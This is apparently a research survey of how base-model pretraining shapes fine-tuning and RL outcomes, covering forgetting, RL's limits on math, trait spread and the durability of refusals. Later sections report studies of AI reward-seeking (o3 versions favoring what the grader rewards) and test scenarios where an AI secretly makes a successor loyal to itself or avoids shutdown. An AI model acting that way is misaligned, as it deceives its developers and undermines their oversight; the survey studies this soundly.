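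Models pretrained for longer are "harder to fine-tune" in the sense that changes to their weights disturb them more easily, not that they resist change. When Springer and colleagues added random noise of a fixed size to a model's weights, its predictions of ordinary text got worse by a larger amount the longer it had been pretrained. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect.

The researchers explain this with a simplified linear network that learns the strongest patterns in its data first. For noise of size γ, learning the nth pattern, of strength σₙ, changes the loss after the noise by at least

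σₙ × (2dγ² − σₙ)

where d is the width of the network. Learning the pattern reduces the loss by σₙ² but gives the noise something more to damage, at a cost of 2dγ²σₙ. Suppose 2dγ² is 0.5. A pattern of strength 2 can lower the final loss by up to 3, but one of strength 0.2 raises it by at least 0.06. Late in pretraining only weak patterns remain, so further learning can do more harm than good once the noise arrives.

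Springer and colleagues found that further training disturbs a model's fit to its pretraining data more when the pretraining dataset is larger. This conflicts with elasticity, under which a larger dataset should act like a stiffer spring and make the fit harder to disturb.

Two later studies suggest that the amount of data matters less than how the optimizer handles it. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) found that this makes the model *sharper*, meaning that small changes to its weights cause larger changes in its predictions. In SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining, sharpness stayed flat until the rate fell, then rose steeply. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.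 Rofin and colleagues describe sharper models as more prone to learn new features and to forget old ones. They acknowledge that the link between learning rate and sharpness is correlational, and most of their experiments used models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, changed sharpness directly. For small changes to the weights,

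increase in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature

where curvature measures how sharply the loss rises in the direction of the fine-tuning. They pretrained small models with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights where the loss stays low even after a small disturbance. In a 60-million-parameter model fine-tuned on code, SAM cut the increase in pretraining loss from 0.5 to 0.1. Both versions had reached the same loss on the code, so the SAM model learned as much and forgot less. Applying SAM to only the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo-2-1B reduced its forgetting after math training by 31 percent.

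The length of pretraining still matters under ordinary methods. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models, and those with more pretraining were more sensitive. Watts and colleagues likewise found that SAM's advantage grew with the number of tokens. But OLMo-7B showed no catastrophic overtraining in the same tests up to 3 trillion tokens, so a large model may need much more data before it appears.

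These studies all measured how well models predict text and perform on benchmarks, rather than their judgments. A model can forget a lot of general text without changing how it judges a broken promise. If judgments do behave like these measures, the same training should shift a sharper base model's judgments more.

Long pretraining can reduce the shift indirectly. If a developer sees that fine-tuning damages a model that was pretrained for a long time, they may choose a lower learning rate, which protects the model's abilities but can also limit what it learns. Someone who compared only the finished models might then attribute the small change in judgment to the base model, when the lower learning rate caused it.

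### Shared circuits

A base model can also be easy to change in general but hard to train on a narrow distinction. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, using very small, two-layer transformers trained on two tasks, copying either the first or the last token of a short string. Four solved examples in each prompt showed which task applied. Some networks were pretrained on equal amounts of both tasks throughout. For others, one task made up 90 percent of the data at first and gradually fell to 50 percent.

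The researchers then fine-tuned the networks to refuse one task while still doing the other. Networks with balanced pretraining also refused many examples of the task they were supposed to keep doing, especially early in fine-tuning, while networks with imbalanced pretraining rarely did.

To find out why, Bruijns and colleagues replaced the second layer's attention output with its average, which removes the information it carries. In the balanced networks, accuracy fell to 52 percent on copying the first token and 43 percent on copying the last. In the imbalanced networks, it fell to 2 percent for the first token but stayed at 99 percent for the last. Balanced pretraining had produced one circuit for both tasks, and imbalanced pretraining largely separate ones. Refusal training then built on the components that had mattered most for the original tasks, so refusals spread more easily where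 the tasks shared a circuit.

This would explain why a base model might learn to accept justified broken promises but start accepting unjustified ones as well. Its criterion for accepting a broken promise shifts, but its sensitivity to the justification hardly changes. Researchers who tested only the justified cases would conclude that the model was easy to train and miss how little it had learned to distinguish the two.

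In a second experiment, networks learned short personal profiles with rules such as "anyone named Bob must be a builder." Profiles that broke the rules made up 40 percent of the data throughout pretraining for some networks, and rose from 5 to 80 percent for others. After fine-tuning on correct profiles, both groups wrote almost no violations when generating freely. But when a prompt directly tested a rule, the networks that had seen mostly correct profiles early in pretraining gave less probability to violations.

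The copying experiment's comparison of refusals includes only the networks that learned both tasks well, which were 22 of the 100 balanced networks and all 100 of the imbalanced ones. One task also made up about 70 percent of the imbalanced networks' training on average, so the result may depend on the total proportions as well as the order. The experiment with profiles largely avoids this second problem because both groups saw a similar number of violations. Bruijns and colleagues say it is not yet clear how far the effects extend to larger models, which learn a vast number of overlapping tasks.

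Liu and colleagues found some related evidence in larger models. They measured how similarly a model represents pairs of values before value training, and used this to predict whether training on one would also change the other. The best activation-based measures correlated with actual spillover at 0.45, compared with 0.05 for a measure based only on the values' written descriptions. We would expect this if the effects of training spread through shared components, although similar activations don't prove that two values use the same circuit.

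The same study gives a reason to doubt that shared circuits explain the differences between model families. The similarities between a model's representations of different values followed much the same pattern across the Olmo and Qwen models, with an average correlation of 0.84. If the same values overlap in both families, the effects of training should spread in similar ways in both.

### The starting point

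A model can appear to resist training because its prior is extreme, as with model C earlier. In Huang and colleagues' equation, the factor p(1 − p) is about five times as large for model D as for C, so the same small change in log-odds moves D's probability about five times as far. C may also shift less than D in log-odds under RL, whereas under SFT it tends to shift more.

Results on medical ethics are consistent with this explanation. *MedConstBench* (2026) compared ten models under four constitutions (written sets of principles for a model to follow). Scores for beneficence, or acting for the patient's good, were already close to their ceiling, with an average of 1.89 on one dataset, and hardly changed under any constitution. Scores for autonomy and justice started lower and changed the most. A general resistance to change can't explain why the same models shifted so little on one principle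 and more on others. However, a score near its ceiling can't rise much even if the model's preference has become stronger.

Researchers can try to correct for the starting point, but the result depends on the correction they choose. When training raises a model's agreement with a value, Liu and colleagues divide the increase by the largest increase possible. A rise from 0.2 to 0.6 and a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 both score 0.5, because each is half the largest possible increase. In log-odds, the first is a shift of 1.79 and the second 0.81. Two models could therefore seem equally easy to train by Liu and colleagues' measure, even though one shifted more than twice as far in log-odds.

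A base model's initial preference or bias does not explain every difference in how much it shifts. In Brazilek and Dunn's experiment on animal welfare, most features of the passages affected Mistral less than Llama, although Mistral had the weaker initial preference. Llama still had room to rise, since passages with moral vocabulary raised its preference score from 0.774 to 0.891. OLMo and T5 both started near zero on one reasoning bias but moved in opposite directions on the same data.

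### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations predict different results when researchers increase the amount of training, match the models' starting log-odds, or change how the models were pretrained.

| Explanation | More training | Equal starting log-odds | Changed pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | A larger shift, but a faster reversal afterwards | The model with more pretraining data still shifts less | The order of the data makes no difference |
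| Long pretraining | A larger shift and more damage to other abilities | The sharper model shifts more | Less sharpness means less damage; data order matters only through sharpness |
| Shared circuits | Cases shift together until training separates them | One model still learns the distinction less well | Learning one task first makes the distinction easier |
| Starting point | The verdict of the more extreme model changes later | The difference disappears | Order matters only if it changes the starting log-odds |

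Matching the starting log-odds is the most useful of these tests because it needs no new pretraining. Researchers could choose questions on which two base models have nearly the same log-odds, give both models the same training on other questions, and compare the shifts. They should select the questions with one set of wordings and measure the shifts with another. Otherwise, some questions would match only because of random errors in the first measurement, and the two models' starting log-odds on them would differ when measured again.

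Researchers should also try several learning rates, as in the comparison of Gemma and Qwen. If one model shifts less at every rate that leaves its general abilities intact, its starting point and a badly chosen rate are both unlikely to be the cause. Measuring both justified and unjustified cases would show whether the model's judgments stayed the same or shifted on both kinds of case together.

Changing the pretraining order is more expensive, but it directly distinguishes elasticity from shared circuits as explanations. Researchers could pretrain two models on the same documents in different orders, with the same learning-rate schedule, and then give them the same post-training. Ji and colleagues' theorem predicts no difference between the models, because it depends only on the size of each dataset. Bruijns and colleagues found a difference in their experiment with profiles, but only in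 very small networks with a made-up language. Ordinary text and models of about a billion parameters would make a much better test.

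## What reinforcement learning can draw out of a base model

A program can check the answers to most math and coding problems, so these problems give the clearest measurements of how a base model limits RL. In experiments from 2025, RL mostly made models more reliable at problems they could already solve sometimes. The models became able to solve few new problems, and they lost the ability to solve some old ones. This limit is weaker for judgments, because almost any base model can produce both a "yes" and a "no", and more depends on where the reward comes from.

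### Many attempts at one problem

Researchers usually compare a model before and after RL by *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the model's score on a test is the average over all the problems. To estimate it, researchers draw n answers, with n at least as large as k, and count the correct ones, c. The chance that k answers picked from those n are all wrong is C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), and the estimate is 1 minus that.

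Measuring pass@k at a large k can show losses that average pass@1 does not. Suppose a base model solves a geometry problem 5 percent of the time and an algebra problem 2 percent of the time, and RL changes these rates to 90 percent and 0.01 percent. Average pass@1 rises from 3.5 to 45 percent, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100 percent to 51 percent, because the trained model will probably fail the algebra problem in all 256 attempts.

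Researchers use pass@256 to find out which problems a model can solve at all, since RL can reward only the solutions that the model samples. A high pass@256 is of little use to someone who can't tell which of the 256 answers is right.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared four pretrained models (Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5) with versions that other researchers had trained on math problems using GRPO. Both versions of each model got the same prompt, without solved examples. The RL-trained models did better on every math benchmark with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts and only one had to be correct. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points with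 128 attempts.

With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck. To check for this, the researchers took the grade-school problems that a model had solved in less than 5 percent of its attempts and read all the solutions that ended in the right answer. The base model had solved 25 such problems and had at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The RL-trained model had also solved 25, with at least one sound solution for 23. Luck therefore explains little of the base model's advantage on these problems. The same check on the much harder AIME 2024 competition covered only about six problems per model.

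Yue and colleagues also conclude that the RL-trained models' reasoning already existed in the base models. Their most direct evidence is that a base model gave the RL-trained model's solutions about the same probability per token as the more likely of its own solutions. This test covered only two AIME problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the pass@k results.

Changing the RL method made little difference. With six common methods, pass@1 after training was 42.6 to 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This is surprising because a penalty for moving away from the starting model should, if anything, help preserve that model's rare solutions. A weight that small would do little to preserve them, but that doesn't explain why pass@128 fell.

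SFT did not have the same limit. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, beat its base model at every k. The limit in these experiments therefore applies when a model learns from its own samples, and a developer with a better source of answers can get past it.

### Problems gained and lost

The main reply came from *ProRL* (2025), which argued that base models catch up with RL-trained models only in areas their earlier training covered well, and that longer RL can extend a model's abilities in other areas. Its method runs GRPO for a long time and periodically resets the reference model, which weakens the original model's influence.

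Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested this claim on ProRL's models. Four of the researchers had also worked on *ProRL*. They compared the models question by question before and after RL, with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question in most tests. A question counted as gained if only the RL-trained model solved it, and as lost if only the starting model did. The last two columns of the table give gains and losses as shares of the questions that each model could have gained or lost.

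| RL-trained model | Gained | Lost | Share of unsolved questions gained | Share of solved questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 48 | 175 | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 28 | 56 | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 16 | 23 | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B (256 attempts) | 83 | 104 | 12.2% | 12.0% |

In all eight models that Wu and colleagues tested, more questions became unsolvable after RL than became solvable, and they conclude that RL keeps models on an "invisible leash". The proportions suggest a milder conclusion, because the starting models had already solved most of the questions and so had many more to lose than to gain. For three of the four models in the table, an unsolved question was more likely to become solvable than a solved one was to become unsolvable, even though the unsolved questions were presumably the hardest. For OLMo, however,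 the two shares were almost equal.

A question counted as lost may still be solvable, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability and RL can't remove a solution completely. If a model fails a question 256 times in a row, its success rate is probably below about 1.2 percent, but it need not be zero. Some questions with very low success rates would switch between solved and unsolved by chance alone. Chance could explain why OLMo lost 104 questions and gained 83, but not why ProRL lost 175 and gained 48.

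Individual tasks show both effects. On a hard graph-coloring task, ProRL raised the share of questions solved in one attempt from 12 to 96 percent, but with 2,048 attempts the starting model also solved them all. On a task about counting animals' legs, the ProRL-trained model solved 28 percent of questions in one attempt, compared with the starting model's 4 percent, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30 percent and the starting model 40 percent. On three other tasks, the ProRL-trained model stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts. RL therefore seems able to extend the range of problems a model can solve, as *ProRL* argues, but this seems to have been uncommon, as Wu and colleagues argue.

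More training did not always help. Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and compared its checkpoints on OlympiadBench. Between steps 30 and 300, gained questions fell from 13 to 5 and lost questions rose from 22 to 61.

In another experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with either SFT or DAPO on the same problems. With one attempt per problem, the DAPO version did better on Minerva, solving 41 percent against 36 percent for the SFT version. With 256 attempts, the SFT version solved 67 percent, the base model 63 and the DAPO version 55. This controlled comparison agrees with what Yue and colleagues found for DeepSeek's model.

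Only the experiments that started from pretrained models directly measure the limits of a base model. Yue and colleagues used pretrained models for math but instruction-tuned or distilled ones for their coding tests. ProRL started from a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Wu and colleagues call that model a base model, but its limits come partly from SFT.

All these figures describe open models of 2025 with at most 32 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues left open whether larger RL runs would overtake the base model. *ProRL* argues that RL can do so, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the same for RL with a curriculum, which controls the order of the training problems. The counting argument from the puzzle world gives a plausible reason why ordering could help. If training on easier problems raises the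 success rate on harder ones, the model starts to sample solutions that RL can reward. The 2025 results are therefore a poor guide to what the largest RL runs can now achieve, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison on leading commercial models without access to their base models.

### Learning from a single problem

Some RL runs improve a model far more than their training data could explain. In *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) reduced RL to a minimum by training small Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on a single math problem, with one attempt per round and a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They compare this to a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem in which a gambler tries slot machines to learn which pays best. Each possible answer corresponds to a machine.

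One of the training problems asks how many hours a school nurse needs to check 90 children for lice at two minutes each. Llama's success rate on this problem rose from about 10 percent to 100 percent in around 200 rounds. Its score on the whole MATH test set of competition problems rose from about 2 percent to about 40 percent. Qwen's test score rose by up to 50 points after training on a single problem.

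Llama can't have learned that much mathematics from an arithmetic problem about lice checks. The training must have made it use abilities it already had, or perhaps just write its answers in the format the checker requires. OLMo also learned its training problems perfectly, but its test scores fluctuated without improving, and in some runs they declined.

OLMo's failure to respond to RL may not be due to its base model, because all three models had already been through their developers' post-training. OLMo's earlier training may already have taught it whatever Llama and Qwen learned from one problem, leaving it nothing to gain. The study would have to start from the pretrained versions to show a difference between base models.

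The prior also mattered within each model. When Llama or Qwen started with a success rate below 5 percent on the training problem, it still learned the answer, but Llama took about 400 rounds. Test scores rose and then often collapsed below their starting level. Using GRPO's advantage instead of the plain reward prevented some of the collapses. RL can therefore teach a model an answer it rarely gets right at first, but doing so can damage its other abilities.

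The scale of the reward mattered as well. When a right answer earned 0 and a wrong one −1, both models failed to learn the problem and got worse on the test. A right answer then changes nothing in the model, and training on a wrong one only makes that answer less likely, without favoring any alternative. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward when it computes the advantage, which would make the two scales equivalent.

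### Random rewards and missing habits

Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that even near-random rewards improved the math performance of Qwen models, but not of Llama models. Hu and colleagues cite this work as a sign that a reward's effect can depend heavily on the model's prior and on biases in the training algorithm.

A coin flip contains no information about which answers are right, so the reward itself can't have taught Qwen anything. A likely explanation is that some part of the algorithm favors answers the model already tends to give. Making a model's most common way of working even more common raises the score only if that way of working is a good one. If an RL method improves only Qwen, the gain may therefore come from what Qwen already tended to do, so researchers should include a run with random rewards as a control.

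Gandhi and colleagues (2025) found that one base model had reasoning habits that another lacked. Such gaps need not be permanent. *OctoThinker* (2025) took a base model that had responded poorly to RL and used midtraining to make it respond better. A model's response to RL therefore depends partly on text that developers can still add to its training before RL begins.

### From solutions to verdicts

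Pass@k is not a useful measure for a yes-or-no verdict, because nearly every base model can reach both verdicts given enough samples. A model that accepts a proposal only 2 percent of the time has a more than 99 percent chance of accepting it at least once in 256 attempts. A long proof, by contrast, may be so unlikely that no practical number of samples contains one.

A model is less likely to produce the right reasoning for a verdict by chance than the verdict itself. Suppose it has to judge whether someone may break a promise of secrecy to report a crime. If its reasoning almost never mentions the victims, RL will have few chances to reward it for taking them into account. The model might learn to write "acceptable" for this case without learning the reason, and then fail on similar cases. Researchers could measure how often a base model's reasoning mentions each relevant consideration,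 though they would first have to agree on which ones are relevant.

RL's tendency to concentrate on a few answers may also carry over to judgments. Wu and colleagues measured how much each model's final answers to a math question varied over 32 attempts. ProRL's average accuracy rose from 54.5 to 65.4 percent, while the entropy of its answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66, equivalent to going from an even choice among 3.7 answers to one among 1.9. This narrowing is desirable when only one answer is right, but on a moral question that divides thoughtful people, similar training could turn a 60–40 split into near-certainty without giving the model any new reason to favor one side.

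The greatest difference is in the reward. Unlike a program that checks a sum, a reward model has biases about values such as honesty and freedom, some of them inherited from its base model. If a reward model tends to favor rejection, RL can strengthen an assistant's default rejection even if nobody intended this. A reward model with a different base might weaken that default instead. The reward model's base may therefore matter more to a judgment than the assistant's own base.

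Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained Qwen3.5-2B, a chat model, on rewards it gave itself. The model answered questions about itself, AI risk and moral dilemmas, then graded each answer from 0 to 9 without being given any criteria. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, except that there were two ways of asking for the grade. The resulting models had very different personalities, including one that loved the universe and one that was loyal to the Party.

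Before training, the model always denied having feelings or being conscious. Afterwards, many versions claimed one or the other, but many of these also answered "yes" to almost any question, so some of the claims reflect a greater readiness to say "yes" rather than a changed belief. Zhong calls the work a toy project, but it shows that training the same model repeatedly can produce very different results when the reward doesn't depend on anything outside the model.

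More deliberate rewards can shift judgments in an intended direction, but again not equally in all models. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to replicate OpenAI's work using RL on realistic scenarios to train traits such as truthfulness. Their training, with 51,200 sampled answers, improved GPT-OSS-20B on new kinds of scenario and on other alignment tests. The effects were much weaker in other models they tried. They suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. Either explanation would account for the weaker effects without assuming that these models generally resist training.

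### Which traits spread

RL can make a trait more common even if the reward has nothing to do with it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyzes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Suppose one round of training multiplies the probability of each answer by w. Probabilities must still sum to 1, so w averages 1 over the model's answers. If z measures how strongly an answer shows some trait, then

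change in average z = average of (w − 1) × z = Cov(w, z)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers that show more of the trait also tend to gain probability. This is called the selection term. A further term, for transmission, covers changes in z itself, since training can alter how strongly the same answer activates a feature inside the network.

Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common even if the trait itself doesn't earn reward. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to careful-sounding answers, whatever their verdict. If careful-sounding answers end in "unacceptable" more often than others do, training will make that verdict more common along with the careful tone.

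To test the equation, the researchers trained a model by GRPO on grade-school math and tracked three features of its activations. They held each answer's feature scores fixed, which removes the transmission term. At the start, one feature correlated positively with reward, one correlated negatively and one was neutral. The initial correlation indicated which way a feature moved, but not how far or along what path. The features leveled off early, while the model's accuracy kept improving. The test was small, with three features and 20 training steps, and it concerned math rather than moral verdicts.

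The equation also clarifies how much a trait's initial frequency matters. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the selection term is

p(1 − p) × (w₁ − w₀)

where p is the share of answers with the trait, and w₁ and w₀ are the average multipliers for answers with and without it. If w₁ − w₀ is 0.1, a trait found in 2 percent of answers gains 0.2 percentage points in one round, and a trait found in 30 percent gains 2.1 points, although both shifts are about 0.1 in log-odds.

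A trait that starts out rare can still become common through training if it is useful in many situations. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to compare behaviors that earn high reward with *reward-seeking*, in which the model reasons about what will be rewarded. Reward-seeking can start out rarer and still dominate after training if the training tasks are varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability requires roughly the same proportional increase in task variety. One explanation is that a trick for one kind of task earns nothing on the others, while reward-seeking can earn reward on all of them.

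Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general theory called Trait Selection Decomposition. The theory is meant to help developers measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that they can change the pressure responsible for an unwanted trait. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. If this holds for large models, a bad habit that is rare in the base model could still become common after broad RL.

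Evidence on whether RL produces reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found signs of it in versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of RL. They taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers wanted another, and later versions more often chose the behavior the grader favored. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RL and did not find the effect. The difference could be due to the base model, the variety of the RL tasks, or the length of training.

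## How long a trained judgment lasts

Training usually continues after a model has learned to refuse harmful requests. Its developer may add further stages, and customers may fine-tune it. This later training can weaken a judgment even if none of its examples concern that judgment. Studies from 2026 suggest that the text a model is trained on before post-training affects how much of a judgment survives, and that a test straight after SFT can miss the difference. This text protects a judgment much less when later training directly contradicts that judgment.

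### One model with six endings

Lu and colleagues took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B that had been trained on about 49 billion tokens, made six copies, and trained each copy on another 500 million tokens, about 1 percent of the earlier total. The copies differed only in the text used for this extra training: ordinary web text, web text chosen with a different filter, writing about norms and AI conduct, safety text, mathematical web pages, or synthetic educational text. The safety text included harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All six copies then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusing, and the same DPO on general preference pairs.

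The researchers measured *refusal erosion*, which is

refusal erosion = refusal rate after SFT − refusal rate after the later stage

with both rates measured on harmful requests. A model can finish with a high refusal rate just because it started with one, so the final rate alone doesn't show how much the later stage removed. The table compares the web-text and safety-text copies, averaged over three sets of harmful requests and three random seeds.

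| | Web text | Safety text |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate after SFT | 89.5% | 88.2% |
| Points lost under DPO | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Points lost under RL on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| Points lost under RL on an arithmetic puzzle | 18.2 | 10.5 |

The two copies also scored within about a point of each other on general ability and following instructions after SFT, so a developer comparing them at that stage would have had no reason to prefer the safety-text copy. Learning less does not explain why that copy kept its refusals, because both copies learned the RL tasks about equally well, with 59.4 and 58.7 percent accuracy on common divisors, and DPO changed their weights by the same amount in a check with one seed.

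The gap remains when measured in log-odds instead of percentage points. DPO lowered the log-odds of refusing by about 1.8 nats in the web-text copy and 1.4 in the safety-text copy. But Lu and colleagues counted written refusals, which can hide a model's confidence in its answers, as with models A and B earlier. The safety text may have increased the model's confidence in its refusals without making them more frequent. If so, the two copies differed before DPO in a way the refusal rates didn't show, and measuring log-odds right after SFT could have identified the weaker copy.

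The other four endings make it harder to say what made the safety text protective. The mathematical text and the differently filtered web text gave no protection. The writing about norms contained more stock refusal phrases than the safety text but had almost no overall effect, so the safety text probably didn't work by teaching such phrases. But after DPO, the copy trained on synthetic educational text did not differ significantly from the safety-text copy in its overall refusal rate, though its protection was weak on one of the three tests.

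### Order and amount

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues trained two copies on both the safety text and the filtered web text, in opposite orders. When the safety text came last, the copy's refusal rate fell by an average of 21 points under DPO. The other copy's rate fell by 36 points, about as much as in copies trained without safety text, so another 500 million tokens of web text were enough to remove the protection.

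The protection also depended on the window's share of pretraining. The researchers repeated the comparison from later checkpoints, keeping the window at 500 million tokens.

| Tokens read before the window | Window as a share of those tokens | Refusal saved by safety text |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | about 0.5 points |

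The middle result is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds. Later checkpoints also differ from earlier ones in other ways, so the researchers also shrank the window at the 49-billion-token checkpoint. A window of 50 million tokens, about 0.1 percent of what the model had seen by then, still had a clear effect, but one of 5 million had almost none. If the effect depends on this share, a 1 percent window for Olmo 3 7B would need about 59 billion tokens, more than half of its 100-billion-token midtraining mix. Lu and colleagues had only 219 million tokens of distinct safety text.

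The result also held in Pythia-1B, a model from another family. DPO lowered refusal by 25.3 points after web text and by 10.5 points after safety text, even though the safety-text version started about five points lower.

Part of what lasted was a general tendency to refuse. In OLMo, the safety text preserved 11.3 points of refusal on toxic requests and 13.5 points on harmless or borderline ones, so it preserved this tendency more than an ability to recognize harm. The copies' outputs differed at most weakly in harmfulness, as rated by a classifier. The safety text also lowered average performance on four benchmarks by 0.9 points. Safety text may not always cause over-refusal, since the two Pythia versions refused harmless requests equally often.

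There is also no good evidence that the effect extends to other judgments. When Lu and colleagues tested sycophancy, the ranking of the copies changed with the scoring method. Tests of values and personality showed no consistent direction. All these models had about a billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

### Reading about good and bad AIs

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, varied the text about AI in the training data of larger models. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They trained one model on ordinary text and another on text from which they had removed most discussion of AI. For other models, they added synthetic articles, lectures and stories in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well or badly. When spread throughout training,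 these documents made up about 1 percent of the text.

Each test question has two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The misaligned action usually gives the AI an advantage, such as more resources or protection from being shut down. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before and after SFT and DPO. The base models' prompts described them as an AI, so the fairest comparison is with the post-trained models that were told "You are an AI assistant."

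| Text about AI | Base model | After post-training, "AI assistant" | After post-training, "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Good AIs, throughout | 9% | 12% | 9% |
| Good AIs, midtraining only | 6% | 20% | 14% |
| Good AIs, after midtraining | 1% | 14% | 9% |
| Bad AIs, throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
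| Bad AIs, midtraining only | 67% | 47% | 42% |
| Bad AIs, after midtraining | 74% | 48% | 43% |

Documents about good AIs still had a large effect after post-training. Compared with ordinary text, spreading them throughout training lowered the base model's log-odds of a misaligned choice by about 2.1 nats, and 1.6 nats of that reduction remained after post-training with the "AI assistant" prompt. Adding them only after midtraining lowered the base model's log-odds by 4.5 nats, but only 1.4 remained after post-training. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because spreading the documents throughout training used about ten times as much of this material.

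A worse base model did not always make a worse assistant. The model that read about bad AIs throughout pretraining made more misaligned choices than the ordinary model before post-training, but far fewer afterward. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target. The result could also be a quirk of one training run, since they couldn't afford to train each model several times.

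An early draft of the work reported that harmless fine-tuning made misalignment rates drift back towards those of the base models, as elasticity would predict. But in a larger test, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the models generally kept their post-training rates. The test was fairly gentle, though, because the models had already seen the multiple-choice questions in midtraining and SFT.

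The good-AI documents did not protect against harmful fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues trained their four main models on the bad medical, financial and sports advice that Turner and colleagues had used to study emergent misalignment. All four began giving misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and none of the pretraining mixes consistently reduced this misalignment.

The model may also have learned just the answers to the test rather than good conduct. The researchers had generated thousands of documents for each of 2,671 test questions. They wrote another 1,503 questions from a textbook, without matching documents, and training on the good-AI documents still cut misaligned choices on these from 40 to 6 percent. That rules out simple memorization, but the textbook questions have the same format as the others and similar themes. Fiction about good AIs had much less effect than the targeted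 documents, and Tice and colleagues say this may be mainly because the targeted documents resemble the test.

Critics also question what the test can show about dangerous AI. A small model choosing between two printed options gains nothing by picking the less safe one, whereas a capable agent might have a real opportunity to take power. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their questions measure inclinations in simple scenarios. Their post-training included no RL, and its safety data focused on misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than on deception or power-seeking by the AI. Post-training against deception and power-seeking might have reduced the differences between the models further.

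Another objection to removing text about AI is that a model that has read little about deception by AIs may choose badly because it doesn't understand what is wrong with an action. This could partly explain why adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, since the added documents often describe an AI considering a misaligned action and then rejecting it.

### Meeting the training data early

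Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, studied durability with material unrelated to safety. They pretrained a 135-million-parameter model on web text, post-trained it on text about music, and then fine-tuned it on chemistry. For some versions, they also mixed part of the music text into the pretraining data. They measured the loss on held-out music text after post-training and again after the chemistry training.

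After post-training, the loss was almost the same regardless of how much music text was in the pretraining data. But after the chemistry training, models pretrained on more music text had forgotten less about music. Feng and colleagues found the same benefit when they replaced either the music or the chemistry data with general instruction data, and a similar benefit in models with a billion parameters.

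Early exposure also meant that those models trained on more music text, so the researchers ran a stricter test in which every model trained on the music text exactly once. Moving some of that text from post-training into pretraining made the models worse at music immediately after post-training but better at it after the chemistry training. A developer who considered only performance immediately after post-training would keep all the music text for post-training, and the model would retain less of its skill through later training.

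Feng and colleagues explain this with a two-layer linear network, in which the strength of each feature is the product of a weight in one layer and a weight in the other. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so a feature whose weights are both zero can't start to grow. Suppose a feature of strength β is useful only for music. If music makes up a share α of the pretraining data, the feature's effective strength there is

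αβ

and the network learns the feature if this exceeds a threshold. A small share can be enough when β is large. Without early exposure, the feature stays at zero, and post-training has to alter features that music shares with other subjects. Chemistry training then overwrites those shared features, but it leaves a music-only feature alone.

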